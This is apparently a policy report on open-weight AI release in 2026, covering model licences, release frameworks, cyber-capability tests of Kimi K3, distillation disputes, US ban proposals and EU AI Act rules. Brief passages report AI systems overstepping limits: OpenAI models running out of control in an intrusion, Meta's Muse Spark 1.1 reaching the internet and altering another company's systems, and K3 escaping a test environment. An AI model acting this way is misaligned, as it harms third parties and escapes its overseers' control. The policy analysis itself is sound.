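GLM-5.2 used the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software. GLM-5.3's weights came with a nearly identical licence that adds one condition for companies that sell access to the model or let customers fine-tune it. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion a year, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, complain that the licence does not define "affiliates", which makes it harder for companies to know whether they are covered. The review requirement puts the licence outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

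As a safety measure, the condition targets the wrong companies. A host of that size usually has lawyers, a security department and ways of checking on its customers, while a small host that does not check its customers needs no review. Criminals who run the model themselves will ignore the licence. The condition may help Z.ai negotiate with large American cloud companies, which would be a legitimate commercial aim but not a safety one. It also does not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai published under the plain MIT licence and that people downloaded almost five times as often as GLM-5.3 in the first days.

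### A framework for deciding

In November Z.ai and Concordia AI set out how a developer should make such decisions. Tse and colleagues start from two kinds of boundary that Concordia AI had earlier drawn up with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as serious help with a biological attack. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line. To judge how close the model is, a developer considers four dimensions. GLM-5.3 could be described on these dimensions roughly as follows.

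| Dimension | What the developer asks | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where will people run the model, and who can oversee them? | Anywhere, with no oversight by Z.ai |
| Threat source | Who might cause harm with it, and with what resources? | Anyone who can run it; altering it takes more skill and computing power |
| Enabling capability | What could the most dangerous altered version do? | At least what the released model can: find flaws as well as any model, and build some attacks |
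| Societal resilience | How well can society prevent the harm or recover from it? | Better tools for defenders, but thousands of known flaws still unfixed |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds society's resilience. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement. That is realistic given how little anyone can measure, but two developers could disagree in good faith about the same model.

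Tse and colleagues want the threshold to be at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones. Suppose a developer's filters and monitoring stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse (an invented figure). If the developer published the weights, the same number of attempts would do ten times as much harm, and could do more if someone improved the model and shared the altered version. To keep the harm at the earlier level, the developer would have to publish a weaker model. They think the threshold could rise again over time if the people who use open models get better at spotting threats.

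The judgement puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone alters the model | Publish the weights, with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or offer a service while deciding about the weights |
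| Red | Over a red line | Suspend the release; if the weights are already public, rely on defences elsewhere |

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release but do not assign it a zone. Z.ai's approach in August fits yellow, since it began with vetted partners and left the weights until last. But most yellow-zone measures depend on controlling access, which is no longer possible once the weights are public, so full publication makes sense only if the risk turned out to be green.

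Society's defences cannot have improved much in 11 days, so a green rating would be justified only if tests showed that even altered versions of GLM-5.3 were less dangerous than Z.ai had feared. The framework calls hostile fine-tuning a necessary test for open-weight releases, and OpenAI published scores from such a test for gpt-oss. Without similar results for GLM-5.3, it is at least as reasonable to call the model yellow and say that Z.ai published it anyway. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which might explain why it does not discuss this.

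The framework also leaves loss of control out of the risks it examines, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. The July intrusion gives some reason to doubt that. OpenAI's models ran out of control in an environment without the usual monitoring and instructions, and many people who download an open-weight model will also run it without them. An agent based on such a model could carry out a similar intrusion without its owner noticing.

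To limit misuse after release, Tse and colleagues suggest that the websites that distribute models, most importantly Hugging Face, could check who downloads them and watch for dangerous versions. But they accept that restrictions on a model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy, which is another reason not to expect much from the GLM-5.3 licence.

### Openness in proportion to proof

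The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, had proposed a stricter form of tiered release in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights under security rules, much as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might not be safe enough for any of these tiers, and most of the world would then have no access to them.

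Both proposals include steps between closed and open release, but they differ on who judges the evidence. Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the developer places its own model in a zone. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They also want evidence to determine when a model moves to the next tier. Z.ai set a release date for GLM-5.3 before the evaluation had finished, planning on the model passing, although it could still have cancelled the release.

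The stricter proposal is harder to carry out. The institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, focuses more on how people apply AI than on the most powerful models. None of them can make a developer in another country wait for its verdict. Letting approved researchers download a model is also risky. Meta did this with the first Llama, which leaked within about a week. A sandbox avoids leaks, but it would not have helped Hugging Face in July, when the company needed a model on its own machines.

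A tier for defenders that let security teams download a model like GLM-5.2 might have helped, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. Trusted access was useless to it at the time because it had not enrolled beforehand. Public weights were the only option for a company that had not planned ahead, but attackers who have prepared can use them just as easily. That risk is probably worth taking for a model that is mainly good at reading logs, but if a model can build attacks as well as Mythos 5, it would make more sense to enrol defenders first.

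## Kimi K3 and the dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which it described as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. By then, American officials had accused the company of stealing from Anthropic, and some wanted to ban Chinese models. Much of the American technology industry had signed a letter defending open weights.

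Some people worried that criminals would use K3 for attacks, others that it was unsafe for the companies running it, and others that the United States would come to depend on China for AI. A measure that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others, so people with different worries often misunderstood each other.

### The model and its tests

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot divided most of the network into 896 parts, and the model uses 16 of them per token, so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests.

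In Moonshot's own comparisons, K3 came close to the best publicly available American models. It scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, against 88.0% for Fable 5 and 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it was about ten points behind Fable. K3 also beat Fable by 42 to 35 on a set of very long programming tasks, but Fable's safety filters had redirected 35% of those tasks to a weaker model. Customers using the two models for similar programming work would see the same difference.

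The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published the results four days before the weights came out. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The other starts the model inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where it has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Most of the figures below come from the agencies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the American score on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

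| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws that the model used to run code of its choice | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not reported | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 |

K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model tested at the time, but it was far behind the leading models. From its one complete simulated attack, the institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone gave it access to the network. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and its designers had built in a route through it.

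K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For a criminal who can't get round those safeguards, the practical difference between K3 and an American model is therefore smaller than the table suggests, and K3 may be more useful on some tasks.

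The assessment was also preliminary. The institutes estimated K3's overall ability from ExploitBench alone. OpenAI had tested a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for hacking, but the institutes reported no such test of K3. The assessment also went out of date quickly, because by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was much better at building attacks.

### Distillation

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026).

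Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to produce the rest. This saves money because a model usually learns a skill like programming through a lot of expensive trial and error, which the teacher's developer has already paid for. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, whereas a customer of a closed service normally sees only the finished text.

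A similar accusation had come in February, when Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

China's government rejected the charge over K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) calls it baseless and points out that Chinese models came out very soon after American ones. This is a fair point about Fable. Because of the export-control directive in June, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. A company with thousands of accounts could collect plenty of answers in that time and use them in the last stage of training, but it could hardly have built the whole model on them. Kratsios published no evidence with the accusation, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early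 to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

The timing does not rule out distillation from earlier Claude models, though, and Anthropic's figures from February are specific enough to take seriously. But even if those figures are right, distillation can improve a model only so far, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which also argues that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

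Distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested. Fable passes hacking requests to a weaker model, so training data collected from its answers would contain few good attacks. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot didn't train it much on that skill.

The Chinese ministry also complained of a double standard, since American companies distil Chinese models. Some do, including Thinking Machines, which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, as Gordon reported. The difference is that Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Kratsios made a similar distinction, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), defending ordinary distillation and condemning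 only the large, covert kind.

The dispute is therefore about who controls a model's answers after a customer has paid for them. American law generally doesn't grant copyright to text written by a machine without a human author, so a developer has to rely mostly on its terms of service and on laws against fraud. If those fail, keeping the weights private protects a company's lead only until a rival has collected enough answers to train its own model. The rival can then publish a model with some of the same abilities but without the monitoring.

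### The campaign for a ban and the reply

Some American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts foreign organisations' access to American technology. It also drafted supply-chain rules against their models. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, and two security offices considered issuing a public warning. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and K3 gave the officials who wanted restrictions a reason to try again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies that stole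 technology through distillation could face sanctions and placement on the Entity List.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-model competitors. One of Axios' unnamed sources said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models.

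The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention China even though China was the reason for writing it. More than 270 companies and other organisations have signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and, despite Sacks's accusation, OpenAI. Anthropic has not. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying top prices, create competition among the companies that run the models, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall a released model and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to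 deal with unlawful distillation through narrow legal measures.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. That risk doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret for the army. Amodei's second fear is that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thinks open weights may well make this more likely, whatever country they come from.

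Amodei proposed three measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones.

The first two would also hurt Anthropic's competitors, so Sacks's suspicion is understandable, but the third would bind Anthropic too. As under California's SB 1047, a model that is dangerous without its safeguards would fail. Mandatory testing might therefore have much the same effect as a ban on the most capable open models, although each model would be judged on its own test results. Amodei admits that the tests would work only if they were global and China agreed to them.

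Some objections to a ban concern civil liberties. Commenters told the NTIA in 2024 that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, could not easily claim that protection, but Americans who want to download K3 might. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 2025 the Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's owner to sell the app or close it in America, but mainly because TikTok collected data about its users. Weights on an American computer need not send anything to China. A ban on hosting K3 might survive in court if officials could show a security risk, but one aimed at the political content of K3's answers would be much harder to defend. A ban on private copies would be even worse for civil liberties,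 because enforcing it would require the government to find out what people keep on their own computers.

### Would a ban stop attackers?

Amodei objects to a ban on business use because malicious users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This seems plainly right, and an example from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, which jointly investigated Chinese models, supports it, although the committees meant it as a warning. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models American businesses such as Airbnb may use would not have protected the banks.

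*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes banning open models as a class but would outlaw any model that failed a safety test. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would apply the law to the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. Attackers could still look for banned models elsewhere, but MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which makes people safer even though some criminals evade it.

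This argument is stronger than it may seem because K3 is so large. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore rent it from a host, and many hosts are subject to American law. But Moonshot also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, and a criminal can rent computers in other countries. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts are the main gap and wants to close it by agreement with China. Without that agreement, a hosting ban would stop casual misuse and inconvenience organised criminals, but it would not affect a foreign intelligence service.

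A ban would also have to come early, because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is one reason Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* rejects an outright ban, though its author, a former State Department official, wants tough measures against Chinese developers.

### Does openness favour defenders?

The signatories say that broad access helps defenders keep up with attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports a narrow version of the signatories' claim, since an open model did a job that closed ones refused. The UK AISI also sees benefits in open weights, including that no provider can change or withdraw the model, and it relies on them for some of its own research. But it warns that developers permanently lose control of a model once they release its weights.

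How much K3 helps defenders depends on who they are. The only attack K3 completed was on a small network with nobody guarding it. A bank's security team can use K3 to look for holes in the bank's systems, but a dental practice or a small-town water company has no such team and probably won't use K3 this way. Even if a model helps attackers and competent defenders equally, attackers can still target organisations that have done nothing to protect themselves.

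The UK institute says defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities spread without safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports the UK institute's estimate that the best open Chinese models lag by 4 to 7 months in these skills, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years.

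Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question, but they can settle only part of it. Testers can measure what a model can do, but not whether a water company will install its software updates in time.

### Prices and adoption

The main cost of restricting Chinese models would fall on the American companies that use them. The table below lists July prices from Gordon. The last column shows what a hypothetical company would pay if its software produced 10 billion output tokens a month.

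| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $500,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $150,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $44,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $8,700 |

These models are not interchangeable. Some use more tokens than others for the same task, and a company that needs Fable for difficult programming could not simply switch to DeepSeek. But much commercial work, such as sorting customers' complaints, is simple enough for the cheap models.

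Open weights usually keep prices low because many hosts can compete to offer the same model, but K3 may be an exception. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Z.ai set the corresponding limit for GLM-5.3 at $10 billion a year, so Moonshot's condition covers far more hosts.

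American companies have adopted Chinese models quickly. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of tokens in late 2024, and by April 2026 models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45%, according to the Manhattan Institute. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), citing the House committees' findings, reports that 60% of requests from the United States in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's traffic doesn't represent the whole economy. It probably attracts customers who shop around on price, which would exaggerate the Chinese share, but it also can't count models that companies run on their own machines.

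Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some simpler work. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5. The US government has also used Alibaba's technology on a website for searching proposed regulations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Anysphere would have the most trouble with a ban because it would have to find another base model and repeat its own training.

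### The House report

The two House committees published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token.

The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare this with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison works only in part, because a company that rents a Chinese model can often switch to another in days, much faster than a telephone company could replace a radio mast. But the chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than network equipment, because someone can download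 one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the 12 recommendations. The committees would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. They also want to penalise illicit distillation and build up American open models.

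Uren found the committees vague about the danger to companies. They warn that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren thinks this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it already treats all model output as untrusted.

The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a request mentioned an unrelated subject such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The Manhattan Institute, which describes both studies, adds that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. The flaws could be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage. The cause hardly matters to a government agency, so a procurement ban seems reasonable until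 somebody can explain the results, but reviewing the code is probably enough for a holiday booking site.

### The tools and where they stand

None of the proposals amounts to a general ban, and by early December the US government had not imposed one.

| Tool | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government review before release | Voluntary, and leaves out open weights |
| Entity List | Includes Z.ai; officials have held back on DeepSeek |
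| Rules against hosting Chinese models | Dropped in 2025; outside experts still propose them |
| Procurement ban | Covers DeepSeek in civilian agencies; the House committees want to extend it |
| Duty to disclose the use of Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Support for American open models | Recommended by the House committees |
| Safe harbour in return for open releases | Proposed by a think tank |
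| Tighter limits on chips | New rule in November; Congress is negotiating more |

In August, the White House settled its framework for reviewing new models. Developers can submit closed models to the government before release, and the framework states that it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed-model companies more than Chinese competition.

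MacCarthy's best argument against leaving open models out of the review is based on Meta's plans. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would exempt that version from the review even though nobody could withdraw the weights if the model did the same thing. K3 also reportedly escaped from a test environment, without breaking into anyone's systems. The government can still test an open model without the developer's help, as it did with K3, but it has no agreed way to ask the developer to delay release.

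The Entity List is a poor tool for keeping Americans away from Chinese models. It restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, not what they may download from it. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face was one of many American users. Listing might slow a laboratory by making chips harder to buy, which is closer to Amodei's first proposal. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that in June the government, wanting to avoid friction with Beijing, held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms that a panel of agencies had approved for listing. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that new listings seemed certain. The closest the government has come since then was on 23 November, when the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary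 of Alibaba. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* notes that the stated reason was the risk of diverting chips, not distillation or open weights.

Supply-chain powers would be more direct. The Just Security contributor points out that the Commerce Department used them in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and could use them to stop American firms from hosting particular Chinese models. The contributor wants tests and standards published first, so that a restriction would look less arbitrary and stand up better in court. A CAISI able to test Chinese models regularly would cost $60 million a year, the contributor estimates. That is little compared with the cost of replacing models across the economy.

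A disclosure duty would be milder than a ban. Under the plan that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed, a company like Airbnb would have to state on its website that it uses a Chinese model. The plan is partly meant to embarrass companies out of using such models. Customers would learn where a model came from but not whether it was safe. A company also might not know that a supplier's product contained a renamed copy of Qwen.

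Uren and several others would rather the government helped Americans build a good alternative. American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam exist, but few developers have switched to them. Hsu argues in *China's AI Has Winning Formula* that releases need to follow a dependable schedule, because companies that build on a model want to know that a successor will follow.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to get such a schedule without a large subsidy. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the proposal, only laboratories that regularly publish capable open-weight models would get this protection, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish,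 and different enough from a company's best work that publishing them wouldn't reveal its secrets. The institute admits that this range is narrow. It could disappear if Chinese developers publish models that an American evaluator would reject, because a safe American release would then always be weaker.

Congress is more likely to act on chips first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and that members of both parties are trying to add stricter limits to the annual defence bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January, and their recommendations will need support from the new majority.

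### China's own controls

The supply of Chinese open models also depends on China's government. Webster thinks it has allowed them because they bring attention, customers and goodwill, and because it expects American companies to run into any serious new danger first, leaving it time to block a Chinese release. The government could stop publication at any time, and Webster suggests that a major cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons might persuade it to.

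Hsu writes that Chinese authorities have reportedly met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some of China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. By November the government had also proposed restricting exports of AI attack tools, according to Ding and Anderson.

Limits on overseas access would come too late for K3, whose weights people have already downloaded. They would matter more for future models, because officials could stop a release before anyone outside the company had a copy. Open publication has continued so far, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. If Beijing did restrict access, American companies could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

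## The European Union's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act already covers open-weight models, while American officials are still arguing about what to require of them. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, wherever the developer is based. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these rules, unless they are among the most powerful.

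The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so developers have good reason to follow them.

As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The duties fall on the model's provider, usually the developer that first supplies it to the EU market under its own name. If a company uploads its model to Hugging Face, the company, rather than Hugging Face, is the provider.

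### What providers have to do

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the models behind them. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the EU's governments and Parliament added three layers of duties for models by December 2023. The strictest layer applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones.

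| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
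| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers wanted to encourage open models because they help research and business. They also reasoned that a developer who publishes the weights and explains how to use them already offers much of the transparency that the Act's technical documentation is meant to provide. But weights do not reveal whose books or photographs a model was trained on, so developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. That policy must respect publishers' opt-outs from training.

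The exemption spares open-source developers some paperwork but no safety testing, because the EU does not require safety tests for closed models without systemic risk either.

### What counts as free and open source

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture, and information about its use, including its abilities, its limits and what people need to build it into a product. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for any of this.

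The developer can keep the training code secret and publish only a summary of the data. A model can therefore be open source under EU law without meeting the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

The Commission interprets "charging" broadly. A developer loses the exemption if it lets academics use a model for free but makes businesses pay, or if people can reach the model only through a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. Requiring users' personal data also counts as charging, unless the developer needs the data only for security. A company can still sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version, as long as the model itself stays free.

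Developers may check users' identities before a download if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country. This is a weak safeguard because the licence must let anyone who passes the check share the weights with anyone else.

Applied to some actual licences, the guidelines give fairly clear answers.

| Licence | Relevant condition | Free and open source under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
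| MIT (GLM-5.2) | Users keep the copyright notice | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts with revenue above $10 billion a year must pass Z.ai's security review | Probably not |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models and take in over $20 million need a separate agreement | No |
| Llama 3.1 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence; no military use | No |

The European Commission explicitly rules out requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Z.ai could argue that its review is a safety measure, because the Commission accepts restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. But a host's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its customers are.

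Restrictions on use are harder to judge. A model whose licence forbids people to design biological weapons should still qualify for the exemption. Llama's ban on military use is much broader, and would stop an army from using the model to translate its maintenance manuals. Llama 3.1 doesn't qualify in any case, because its licence also limits users.

### Systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a model makes it more transparent without reducing the danger it poses.

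The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Notification may be due before training starts, since companies plan large training runs in advance. The provider then must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

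A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but promising good safeguards is not enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact.

The meaning of "most advanced" changes as better models appear, so a provider may be able to argue that its model no longer belongs in the strict group, although the model is as dangerous as before. Judging each release only against earlier ones has the same weakness.

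### Two worked examples

For a typical language model, the European Commission suggests a standard estimate of training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per weight for each token during training. It does about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

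| Model (invented) | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Can use the exemption if the release qualifies |
| Larger | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk, so no exemption |

Because Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, its training would cross the compute threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. The Commission's examples include much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so K3 is very probably above the threshold. If so, the conditions in its licence make little difference to its developer's duties.

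Providers must also count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating any private training text with a model, including text they discard. Their estimate may be off by up to 30%.

### Monitoring a model after publication

The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. The Commission can also ask the provider to correct the model or recall it from the market.

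A company that has published the weights can do only part of this. It can monitor its own paid service, test altered versions that people post, and publish a corrected model. But it can report only the incidents it hears about, and a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly reflects this. Özcan and colleagues note that it encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models.

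The Code does not settle what to do about a model that is safe only with its safeguards on. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model, and the guidelines set no level of danger above which a developer should keep them private. A strict regulator could conclude that removable safeguards do not reduce the risk enough, which would effectively ban publishing the model, much as under California's SB 1047.

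### Who is responsible for a modified model

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects what the model can do or how risky it is. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computation used for the original. For the larger model in the table, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which few companies can afford.

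Harmful modifications usually need far less computation. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the hostile fine-tuning used 305 million tokens on models originally trained on 550 billion. That is about 0.06% of the original computation, or one six-hundredth of the rule's threshold. A person who removes K3's refusals and posts the result would therefore normally not count as the modified model's provider. The Commission could still depart from its rule of thumb if the change in risk was large enough, but it would have to identify the person first.

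This leaves much of the responsibility with the original developer. The Commission reasons that developers cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk, which implies that they should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That seems fair when someone removes a model's refusals, since every developer knows this will happen. It is less fair if somebody finds a new way to add a dangerous skill that takes little compute.

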